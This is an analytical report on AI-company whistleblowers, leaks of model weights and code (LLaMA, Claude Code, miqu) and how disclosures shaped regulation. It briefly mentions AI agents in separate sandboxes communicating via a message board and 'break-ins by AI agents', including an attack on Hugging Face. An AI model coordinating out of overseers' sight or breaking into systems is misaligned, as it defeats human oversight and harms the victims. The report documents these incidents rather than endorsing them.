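The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would be useful regardless of who is right about the dismissals. A company is entitled to decide what its staff tell an evaluator, but employees who have to guess at the limits will tend to say less than the company would have allowed.

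### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who later wrote about weak security at AI companies, had a similar dispute with OpenAI in 2024, when the company dismissed him for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised at work did not lead to his departure.

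Aschenbrenner said OpenAI also objected to his telling a think tank and a friend that advanced AI would probably become a government project. He replied that such conversations were normal at the company, and several dozen former colleagues agreed, according to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #8*. Zvi thought the complaints looked like the result of an unsuccessful search for misconduct. He added that it would be much worse if OpenAI really did dismiss people for discussing non-confidential facts.

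In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives. CNN, citing The Wall Street Journal, linked the dismissal to her opposition to the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. According to the Journal, OpenAI's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denied discriminating against anyone. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

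In each of these disputes OpenAI gave a reason based on the employee's conduct and denied that dissent played a part. A company could give such a reason whether it wanted to get rid of a critic or had a real conduct problem. Better evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. If staff who had never criticised the company kept their jobs after sharing similar documents with outsiders, the suspicion of retaliation would be much stronger. OpenAI has the personnel records needed for this comparison, and a court or regulator could demand them.

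### The search for leakers and its effect on staff

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT to find the sources of leaks, with access to the company's internal messages, e-mails and documents. According to AIWI's summary, staff fed it news articles, and it compared the text with internal material to identify who had access to the leaked information. The Information's story relies mainly on one anonymous source, so its details are less certain than if documents supported them.

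Companies have a legitimate interest in finding someone who sells their secrets. But access to a document does not prove that a person leaked it, and a text-matching tool cannot distinguish a thief from someone with a legal right to report a danger. Legal scholars raised questions about California's labour law, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for transparency. No public evidence connects the tool with the October dismissals.

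Other companies have discouraged critics by different means. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her critical book about the company. Transformer reports that when she appeared in London in late 2025, she made a show of sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook. Another AI company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing systems.

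Insiders now seem to prefer anonymity. AIWI selected 30 anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. It counted more anonymous cases in that one year than named cases in nearly a decade. Fear of retaliation is a likely cause, but the press also covered AI companies much more heavily in 2025 than in earlier years, and such coverage normally includes anonymous sources.

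Fear has not stopped everyone from speaking. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, though signing a general request to the government is much safer than complaining about one's own managers. In November, weeks after the dismissals, Mills found more than two dozen sources willing to discuss the dangers of unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Neither number measures how many of their colleagues stayed quiet. Petitioners and press sources chose to speak up, so they may be braver or more worried than the rest of the staff. A useful survey would put the same questions to a random sample from each company and report the response rate. A low rate would be a serious problem, because the people most afraid of their employer might also be the least willing to answer.

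### Whether leaks make companies restrict access

Defenders of strict confidentiality argue that leaks hurt safety, because a company that cannot trust its staff lets fewer of them see evidence of danger.

The clearest documented example of a company restricting internal information after a leak comes from Facebook. In October 2021, days after Frances Haugen testified to the Senate, The New York Times reported that the company was closing some of its internal discussion groups on platform safety and election protection to most employees. Facebook told staff that it wanted to reduce leaks. Employees who worked on other things lost access to discussions that a safety-minded employee would want to see.

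OpenAI has also restricted access, but mainly to guard against espionage by foreign rivals, a threat it would have faced even if no employee had ever spoken to a journalist. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had adopted "information tenting", under which only staff admitted to a project could discuss it. OpenAI tightened its security further after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January. Anthropic's rule that two people must approve access to model weights likewise protects against theft.

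Researchers at OpenAI have also complained about limits on publication. Four people told Wired in 2025 that the company had become more guarded about releasing research on AI's economic harms, and at least two researchers left, according to AIWI. This caution kept findings from the public, but it is not evidence that OpenAI hid them from its own staff.

The effects of the October dismissals are not yet known. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access, but they did not claim to have seen either happen. OpenAI denied that it was retreating from its commitments.

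Even when a leak leads to restrictions, managers choose what to restrict. Very few people need to copy a model's weights, so a company can guard them closely with little harm to safety. Many more people can make good use of a test result or an incident report. The OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May had spotted agents from several sandboxes communicating. This would have been harder to notice if each employee could have seen only one sandbox.

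## What leaked code and weights have done to competition

Companies often justify secrecy by saying that a leak would hand their lead to a competitor. Several leaks provide a rough test of this claim, although none involved the weights of the best model at the time.

### What a rival gains from each kind of leak

A rival that obtains a model's weights can run the model, fine-tune it and train other models on its answers. But the rival does not get the training data, the computers or the lessons of failed experiments, which it needs to build the next model. An established company would also find it hard to sell a stolen model openly, because the owner could sue over the trade secret. Criminals, hobbyists and foreign governments have less to fear from a lawsuit, so they may gain more.

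A rival can learn from a leaked harness how to get better work out of a model it already has. This saves engineering time, but rivals can also learn a good deal about a harness just by using the product.

Training methods can be worth more than weights to a rival with plenty of data and computing power, because the rival can reuse them on later models. They are also hard to keep inside a company, since an engineer who changes jobs remembers what worked.

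A rival that obtains a product plan learns which features to copy and when to launch its own. The plan loses most of its value once the features are on sale.

Suppose company A is eight months ahead of company B. A has just finished a model and will finish a better one in six months. If nothing leaks, B will match today's model in month 8 and the better one in month 14. The table shows how a leak today might change those dates. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that A's next model uses much the same methods as today's.

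| What leaks | When B matches today's model | When B matches the next model |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Month 8 | Month 14 |
| **Weights** | At once | Month 14, or perhaps 12 if the stolen model helps B's researchers |
| **Training methods** | Month 4, after B trains its own model | Month 10 |
| **Harness** | Month 8, though B's agents improve sooner | Month 14 |
| **Product plan** | Month 8, though B may copy a feature sooner | Month 14 |

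If company A's model weights leak to its competitor B, A loses its lead for six months, until it finishes its next model and is again six to eight months ahead. If A's methods leak instead, B gains nothing on the first day, but A's lead is halved for as long as both companies use those methods.

Open-weight models make the stolen weights less valuable. If the best open-weight model is four months behind A's best, B will be able to legally download one as good as today's model in four months. The leak then saves B four months instead of eight.

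### LLaMA, 2023

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the models outperformed OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests.

About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download LLaMA's smallest and largest versions, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023). The link was a torrent, so people who had the files passed them directly to each other. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. Llamanon has never been publicly identified, so their motive is uncertain, and they gave no warning about the model.

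Meta responded with takedown requests, including a March 21 notice to GitHub (Meta, 2023) against llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. Ten days later GitHub received a counter-notice denying that the project infringed any copyright. Takedowns could do little by then, because a torrent has no central host that can remove the files. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* relays a complaint that Meta was using copyright to protect its model while arguing against copyright claims from everyone else.

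Meanwhile, developers had started adapting LLaMA. The programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version running on a MacBook. Three projects from that month became especially influential.

| Project | Date in 2023 | What its makers did | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **llama.cpp** | March 10 | Georgi Gerganov wrote software that runs LLaMA on an ordinary laptop | No training costs |
| **Alpaca** | March 13 | Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model | Under $600 |
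| **Vicuna** | March 30 | Researchers from several American universities fine-tuned a larger LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared | About $300 |

These prices impressed people, but they cover only adapting a model that Meta had already paid to train. Training the largest LLaMA took about a million hours of chip time.

The leak probably did not cause all three projects. Meta was already giving LLaMA to academics, and *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed them with Meta. University researchers could have built Alpaca and Vicuna with authorised copies. Even BasedGPT, a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech and one of the first notorious uses of LLaMA, came from an engineer who said he had downloaded the model legitimately. But Gerganov's software would have had a much smaller audience if hobbyists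 had not been able to get the weights, so the leak's clearest effect was to increase the number of people who could take part.

Other developers were also releasing good open models. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had come out in 2022, and by early June 2023 the American start-up MosaicML and a research institute in Abu Dhabi had both released new models that allowed commercial use. The institute's Falcon-40B was roughly as good as the largest LLaMA, which suggests that the leak gave the public a model of this quality about three months early. The true figure could be larger if LLaMA's popularity encouraged others to publish their models sooner.

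Within days of the leak, Meta said that it would not discontinue its open research (Guzman, 2023, *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*). It released Llama 2 that July under a licence that allowed most commercial use, followed by Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025. The leak may have made this choice easier by showing Meta how much work outsiders would do on its models for free. Luke Sernau, an engineer at Google, argued in an internal memo, itself leaked in May 2023, that Meta was the clear winner for this reason. He also warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open developers, a claim that looks weaker because closed models were still ahead in 2026.

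### Claude Code, 2026

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic exposed Claude Code's source code by publishing an update that included a file meant for internal debugging. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the file pointed to an archive of the full code on the company's cloud storage. A researcher, Chaofan Shou, quickly noticed the leak.

The leaked archive contained about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files, and Anthropic blamed a mistake in packaging the release. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards to save time. Anthropic denied that this had happened. An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its code in February 2025, and Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice over Claude Code the following month (Anthropic,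 2025).

Within hours, developers had copied the new code across GitHub. According to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, GitHub reported processing a takedown against a network of about 8,100 repositories, the pages where developers store code. Live in the Future explains that GitHub disabled the entire network because Anthropic had claimed that most of the copies in it infringed. Several reports, including *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, say that Anthropic sent 8,100 notices, but this seems to be a misunderstanding.

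The network included copies of material that Anthropic had published deliberately, so developers who had done nothing wrong lost their pages. AI News' *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos trying to yank its leaked* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this an accident and cut its takedown request back to one repository and 96 copies.

Even a well-aimed takedown would have been only partly effective. A Python rewrite of the program, called Claw-Code, appeared overnight. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* describes a programmer who used AI tools to make such rewrites and keep the code available. Copyright protects the way someone wrote a program but not the methods it uses, so a company has a weaker claim against a thorough rewrite than against a copy. Because AI has made rewriting very easy, a takedown notice is less useful to the owner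 of leaked code than it was a few years ago.

### What Anthropic's competitors learned

The leaked code gave competitors a detailed look at Anthropic's product plans. It contained finished but unreleased features, such as an assistant that keeps working in the background when the user is idle, and a way for Claude to review past sessions and apply the lessons to later ones. It also exposed data on how internal models performed. Another part of the code could feed false information about Claude's tools to competitors who tried to train their own models on Claude's output. Competitors who know this can try to filter it out.

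Axios called the exposure a free engineering education for every competitor, but did not expect it to sink Anthropic. Paul Price, a security specialist quoted in Live in the Future, thought it "more embarrassing than detrimental" because it did not include the model's weights or training data.

Price's view seems closer to the truth for Anthropic's largest rivals. OpenAI and Google had published the code of their coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in 2025. They would be unlikely to have done so if they thought a harness was their main advantage. Outside developers had also partly reverse-engineered Claude Code before the exposure. Start-ups that could not afford to build a comparable harness probably learned more from the exposure than these rivals did.

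Anthropic's revenue showed no obvious damage. In early April 2026 the company announced that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. This rules out an immediate collapse but little else, because nearly all of that growth came before the exposure and customers pay mainly for the model, which did not leak.

Rivals' later products are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's Codex could already work on tasks in the background in 2025, so a similar feature in a later product would not prove that anyone had copied Anthropic's. No major competitor is known to have admitted using the code, but a company that had used it would have good legal reasons not to say so.

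### Mistral's "miqu"

The weights of a more capable model than LLaMA, made by the French company Mistral, also leaked. Around January 28, 2024, someone using the name "Miqu Dev" posted the model on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mensch's description is the only explanation of the motive, and nothing suggests that the employee was trying to warn anyone.

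Mensch described the leaked files as a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The leaked model still equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users. The Decoder reports that in one test only GPT-4 did better. Mensch left a comment on the page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand the model's removal.

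Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, about a month later. In March 2025 Mensch told Fortune (2025) that revenue had grown 25-fold in a year, but he would not say from what base. The base may have been very small, and revenue might have grown faster without the leak. Still, Mistral could be relaxed about an old model because it had a better one coming, much like company A in the example.

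### Source code from Yandex and Twitter

Neither of these leaks involved a large language model, but they show what rivals can do with a big company's software without the company's other resources.

In January 2023 someone posted nearly 50 gigabytes of code from Yandex, Russia's largest search company, on a hacking forum. Yandex denied being hacked and blamed a former employee, according to Vumetric's *Yandex denies hack, blames source code leak on former employee* (2023). The files were dated the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Grigory Bakunov, a former Yandex developer who did not claim to know the leaker, inferred that the motive was political, partly because the person had apparently not tried to sell the code to competitors. CyberScoop's *Racial slurs discovered in leaked Yandex source code* also reports that he estimated the code might be up to 90% similar to the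 current version, though Yandex called it outdated.

The leaked code covered most of Yandex's services, but Mezha (2023) thought that someone without the company's internal tools probably could not fully reproduce any of them. Search Engine Land's *Yandex scrapes Google and other SEO learnings from the source code leak* points out that the code repeatedly referred to internal wikis that had not leaked. People who work to raise websites' search rankings benefited more directly. *Yandex Data Leak* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the first files revealed 1,922 factors that Yandex used to rank pages. Yandex nevertheless remained Russia's leading search engine.

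A similar leak of Google's search documentation exposed more than 14,000 attributes, or types of data that Google may use. ProMarket compares these to a list of ingredients without the recipe, because the documents did not show how Google weighs them.

The Yandex leak exposed misconduct, whatever the leaker intended. Yandex (2023) admitted that its code violated its own policies. In some cases the company had transferred taxi drivers' contact details and licence numbers from one taxi company to another. Its grocery service could promote a product without telling customers it was an advertisement. Yandex apologised and said it had fixed or was fixing many of the problems. An employee who knew about the transfers of drivers' data could have reported them with a few lines of code, without leaking the rest.

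Twitter's leak was smaller and its origin is less certain. In March 2023 the company found parts of its source code on GitHub, in an account called "FreeSpeechEnthusiast". The name looks like a joke about Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous October and called himself a free speech absolutist. *Elon Musk is hunting for the leaker who published Twitter’s source code* (Pringle, 2023) reports that executives suspected someone who had left in the previous year. That description fit many people, since about three-quarters of the staff had gone since Musk took over. Twitter asked a court to make GitHub identify the user, but the person's identity and motive have not been publicly established.

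Some reports suggested that the code was available for months, but logs obtained by TorrentFreak suggest that it appeared early on March 24 and that GitHub removed it the same afternoon (*Twitter Hunts Down Github User Who Leaked Company’s Source Code*, 2023). A week later Twitter published much of its recommendation code itself, as Musk had already promised.

When Meta launched a competing service, Threads, that July, Twitter threatened to sue, accusing Meta of hiring former Twitter employees who knew its secrets. Meta denied this. Twitter's accusation did not depend on the code from GitHub.

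### The Huawei account

*盘古之殇* ("The Sorrow of Pangu"; hw-whistleblower, 2025) is a long account of how Huawei developed its Pangu models, written by a self-described Huawei employee and based partly on what colleagues had said. It accuses a Huawei team of copying rivals' models. The writer wanted to expose what they saw as an internal cover-up. They released no code or weights, and they attached no company records for fear that Huawei's security staff would trace them. They wrote that colleagues had considered reporting the matter internally, but that managers had reportedly stopped them.

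Huawei's lab rejected the allegation of copying before this account appeared, saying that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The company also said it had complied with open-source licences, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy*. HonestAGI's outside comparison, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), found similarities between Huawei's model and Alibaba's in several parts of the network. But even hw-whistleblower conceded that HonestAGI's analysis might not be strong enough, and the dispute remains unresolved.

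If the account is true, it shows why weights alone are not enough for a company to keep up with its rivals. The team allegedly started with Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, then used Qwen 2.5 and finally DeepSeek-V3, all released within about eight months. The team had to copy again each time a better model appeared. According to the writer, disguising one copy took more computing power than training a comparable model from scratch would have. After several failures, another team learned to train its own competitive model.

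The weights of all these rival models were public, so Huawei could have used them openly under their licences, and hw-whistleblower's post gave competitors very little technology.

### Whether leaks speed up the race

The LLaMA leak clearly gave more people access to a capable model, but there is much less evidence that it made the leading companies move faster. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak, but had finished training it the previous August. The other leaks involved old models or ordinary software, and there is no good evidence that any of them affected when a leading company trained or released its next model.

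However, a leak in 2026 could help a rival more than these leaks did. LLaMA could not do much AI research, whereas the newest models, as Amodei pointed out, help to build their successors. The weights of such a model would give a rival some of the know-how it used to lack. In the earlier example, if the stolen model let company B work twice as fast, B would match A's next model in month 7 instead of month 14, only a month after A finished it. B would still need enough chips to run the stolen model and train the new one, so a well-funded company or a government would benefit far more than a start-up.

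Past cases therefore probably understate the danger of a frontier model's weights leaking today. They are a better guide to leaks of harness code, whose value still depends on the model used with it.

### Whether leaks weaken monopolies

The LLaMA leak gave students and small companies a kind of model that only large laboratories could afford to train. But prices were already falling. On March 1, 2023, shortly before the leak, OpenAI had started selling developers the model behind ChatGPT for a tenth of the price of its earlier equivalent.

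Authorised releases have done more for competition than leaks. Meta allowed companies to build products on Llama 2, and Mistral used it to make the model that later leaked as miqu. Investors would probably not have funded a business built on the leaked LLaMA, because Meta's licence prohibited commercial use. Leaks also do not always affect the most powerful companies. Mistral was a small challenger to OpenAI and Google when its weights leaked.

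Data centres, customers and skilled staff are large parts of a leading AI company's advantage, and a leak of its code does not transfer them to anyone else.

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, which weakens the competition arguments both for and against leaking. If an insider publishes a model to break a monopoly, the public gets something it would soon have had anyway. A company that says such a leak would destroy its business has to explain why the next open model won't.

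## Whether disclosure changes what regulators and companies do

Regulators and companies often act soon after a whistleblower's disclosure, but they might have acted anyway. In this section, a link between a disclosure and a response counts as documented if those who responded cited the disclosure or changed what it exposed. The link is plausible if the timing and subject fit but other causes could also explain the response. It is unsupported if the only evidence is the order of events, or if the dates contradict it.

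### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

In July 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the SEC. The insiders alleged that the company's agreements made staff seek its consent before giving information to federal authorities and give up their right to whistleblower rewards. They wanted the SEC to investigate and to fine OpenAI for each unlawful agreement.

Senator Chuck Grassley's office passed the complaint to reporters, and on August 1 Grassley wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements. His office cites that letter as background to his AI Whistleblower Protection Act and restrictive agreements as a reason the bill is needed, so the link from the insiders' disclosures to the bill is documented. Twenty-two groups supported the bill in a 2025 letter to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee, arguing that employees had consistently warned of technology's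 risks before regulators did. Congress had not passed the bill as of early December 2026.

The complaint's effect on OpenAI is harder to establish. The company had already dropped its ban on criticism in May because of press coverage. It published a whistleblowing policy in October, and the complaint plausibly contributed to that, along with the *Right to Warn* letter and questions from other senators. The SEC is not known to have penalised OpenAI over the agreements. It seldom confirms its investigations, so its silence is weak evidence that it did nothing, but any claim that the complaint led it to act is unsupported.

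### Meta's chatbot policy

The strongest example of disclosure prompting action is the Meta policy that allowed chatbots to flirt with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, before Reuters published its story on August 14, 2025. The next day, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Forty-four attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies on August 25, citing the revelations about Meta's policy.

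AIWI also credits the leak with prompting an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and an overhaul of Meta's rules for teenagers. In September, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. But parents had already sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers, so it is plausible but not certain that the leak contributed to the inquiry.

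This case was easy to respond to for several reasons. Meta had written the policy itself, and its legal staff, engineering staff and chief ethicist had approved it, so the company could not call it a rumour. Nobody needed technical training to see what was wrong. Meta could also fix the document at almost no cost by deleting a few paragraphs. An insider who says that a company should delay its next model is asking for something far more expensive, on evidence that experts dispute.

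Even here, the documented change is to a policy. Someone would have to test Meta's chatbots to find out whether they then responded differently to children.

### Coxon and the New York City Council

Jacob Coxon testified to the New York City Council on October 5, 2026. The council was then considering ten bills on AI (Stan, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, 2026). Coxon told the council that AI companies' habit of moving fast and fixing things later "works for a photo sharing app" but not for AI (Associated Press, *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council*, 2026). He also said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

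Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, unveiled the bills on September 25, before Jacob Coxon testified, so his testimony cannot have prompted them. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Menin asked him to appear while the council was considering the bills.

His resignation on September 8 might have influenced the bills. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes a statement in which Menin said that whistleblowers "are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". The package would also pay whistleblowers a share of the fines when companies break the law. But when asked about the bills in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026), Menin talked about how little AI was regulated compared with barber shops and nail salons. The New York City Council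 announced the companies' testimony as their first under oath "Since Recent Incident Reports", a reference to the break-ins by AI agents. The resignation could plausibly have contributed to the bills, but the break-ins are a strong rival explanation.

The hearing did get the companies on record. Menin asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the worst-case risk, and none gave a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the exact percentage did not matter and companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Critics can now hold OpenAI to that standard. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, did not attend despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to take it to court.

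None of this had become law by late October, when Tomkowitz (2026) set out the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. He argued that whistleblower bounties, private lawsuits and possible criminal penalties would together create "substantial litigation risk", and that the state's RAISE Act might make the city's bills unnecessary.

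Two other former insiders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, testified remotely under subpoena. Turner, who had worked at Google DeepMind, described trying from inside the company to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon. He sent Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed the contract while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals.

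Gioino writes that the response in Washington to Coxon's resignation had consisted of "letters and investigations" by late September. The most substantial response came from Coxon's former employer, Anthropic. Within a week of his posts, Dario Amodei committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. The posts plausibly prompted this commitment, but that is not documented, and Amodei also had the Hugging Face attack and the recent speed of AI progress to worry about.

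A warning in Anthropic's share prospectus has a weaker connection to Coxon. After his posts, Azeem Azhar wrote that an honest company would mention extinction in its filing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Reuters obtained the prospectus later that month, and that it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers usually spend months drafting such documents, and there is no evidence that Coxon's posts changed this one.

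### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

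No published account credits insiders with the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far.

Insiders could still have contributed indirectly. Coxon's widely read posts surely added to the public's fears. Amodei, who signed the accord, had proposed outside evaluators two weeks earlier, and the accord includes a version of that idea. But Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps, and Trump had dismissed fears of AI as a "hoax".

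The New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored two employees' warnings about security came too late to matter. It appeared on the day of the signing, midway through Altman's speech at a developer conference. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before, citing safety, but no public evidence connects that decision to any insider's disclosure.

The accord did little for insiders in return. OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers two days later.

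### AIWI's 22 cases

AIWI has made the broadest attempt to record what disclosures achieve. It reports that disclosure led to some change at the company in all six of its named cases. The changes did happen, but most of their links to the disclosures look weaker when other events at the time are considered.

| Insider | Change that AIWI links to the case | What else happened | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
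| **Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI** | California's SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill | Other insiders also exposed OpenAI's agreements | Plausible |
| **Frances Haugen, Facebook** | The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act | Officials had published both proposals before her disclosures | Plausible for amendments only |
| **Jack Poulson, Google** | The end of a censored search engine for China | Leaked documents had exposed the project a month before he resigned, and many colleagues protested | Plausible |
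| **Lukasz Krupski, Tesla** | A recall of 2 million cars | Regulators had opened an investigation in August 2021 after crashes into parked emergency vehicles | Plausible |
| **Shane Jones, Microsoft** | Safety updates to an image generator | Microsoft blocked several of the prompts at issue within days of his public complaint | Documented |
| **Timnit Gebru, Google** | A new unit for responsible AI | Google was also facing an outcry over her dismissal | Plausible |

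In its announcement, AIWI first states that Kokotajlo's case "influenced several pieces of legislation", but later describes the direct link to policy as unknown. The second statement is better.

Some of the claims about the sixteen anonymous cases rest on timing alone. AIWI lists a French police raid among the results of a Washington Post story about Grok, published on February 2, 2026. Police searched X's Paris office the next day, but prosecutors there had been investigating the company since January 2025, and such a search takes more than a day to plan. AIWI also links insiders' accounts of disorder at xAI to Turkey's decision to block Grok in July 2025. Grok had insulted Turkey's president in public posts, which the Turkish authorities could see without an insider's help.

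Anonymous engineers told reporters in May 2025 that Meta's delayed Llama 4 Behemoth model was not ready. AIWI lists Mark Zuckerberg's later hiring of a new chief AI officer among the consequences of this disclosure, but the disclosure may not have prompted the hiring, since Zuckerberg presumably already knew that the model was late.

### How selection inflates success

A disclosure that leads to a recall or a new law makes news, while one that leads to nothing often leaves no public record. Suppose insiders make 200 disclosures and 20 of them lead to change. A researcher using public sources might find 18 of the 20 successes but only 18 of the 180 failures. Half of the researcher's cases would then be successes, although the true rate is 10%.

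AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70 that it had reviewed, all of which somebody had noticed. If all 22 had led to change and none of the others had, the rate among the reviewed cases would be at most 31%. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side, and it asks readers to share the collection with insiders who are deciding whether to speak. For those insiders, the collection is evidence of what a disclosure can achieve, but not an estimate of their own chances.

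Whether a disclosure counts as a success also depends on the threshold, since "some form of company-level change" covers both a cancelled project and a few blocked prompts. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw its image generator until it was safer, but Microsoft never did.

Selection can also hide successes, such as the concerns that managers settle quietly.

### Frances Haugen and the Digital Services Act

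AIWI claims that Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" the EU's Digital Services Act, but she cannot have been the source of its requirements that the largest platforms assess the risks they create, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. Those requirements were already in the proposal that the European Commission published on December 15, 2020. The first news stories based on Haugen's documents appeared in September 2021, and she revealed her name that October.

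Frances Haugen testified to a committee of the European Parliament on November 8, 2021, while legislators could still change the text of the Digital Services Act. The Parliament adopted its position in January 2022, and negotiators agreed on the law that April. Some protections were strengthened in that period, including a ban on using minors' personal data to target advertising at them. Many members of the Parliament had wanted tighter limits on such advertising before they heard of Haugen, so she may have helped them win support for an idea they already had.

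The British case is similar, but Haugen's influence is easier to trace. She did not prompt the Online Safety Bill, which the government had published in draft in May 2021. But a parliamentary committee examining the draft heard her in October and drew on her evidence in its December report.

Both examples suggest that timing matters a good deal. Haugen gave legislators evidence when they already had a bill to amend and most of them wanted to pass one. Coxon had the same advantage in New York but not in Washington, where Trump promised on the day of the accord that the government would not limit AI's development.

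### What research on corporate fraud adds

Economists have studied fraud whistleblowers with much larger samples. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous and traced who first exposed each fraud. Of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC only 7%.

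Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive up to 30% of what it recovers. The law is especially relevant in health care, because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities.

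There is also evidence that the prospect of whistleblowing changes how companies behave. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) compares companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards when Congress created the SEC's program with companies that already faced similar state laws. Accounting fraud became 12% to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies, relative to the comparison group. Having that group makes the study better evidence of cause than any collection of cases. Its result also covers fraud that never happened, which a list of whistleblowers leaves out.

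Some of this should carry over to AI. Employees in both settings know things that auditors and regulators do not, and they face severe consequences for speaking up. Regulators have a poor record of finding fraud even though companies must publish audited accounts, which is a reason to doubt that they would find hidden dangers in AI models on their own.

The findings on rewards transfer less well to AI. Fraud is illegal and has usually already happened, and the penalty funds the reward. A dangerous model may not break any law, so there would be no fine to share. New York City's proposal has this limitation because it would pay only when a company has committed a violation. AI researchers may also have millions of dollars in equity, so a modest reward would not make up for what they could lose. The deterrent effect depends on regulators punishing what whistleblowers report, and the United States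 has few binding rules on AI for them to enforce.

### How the incidents of 2026 came out

Insiders were not the first to reveal the year's most important incidents. Even Koch and his co-authors, who campaign for whistleblowers, credit the victim with announcing the July attack and outside investigators with finding a later one. The state attorneys general and members of Congress responded to the victim's disclosure with letters in August, which was faster than most responses to insiders have been.

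A victim has several advantages. Hugging Face had its own logs and had signed no confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. It could also name a concrete harm, so officials did not have to decide whether to believe a prediction.

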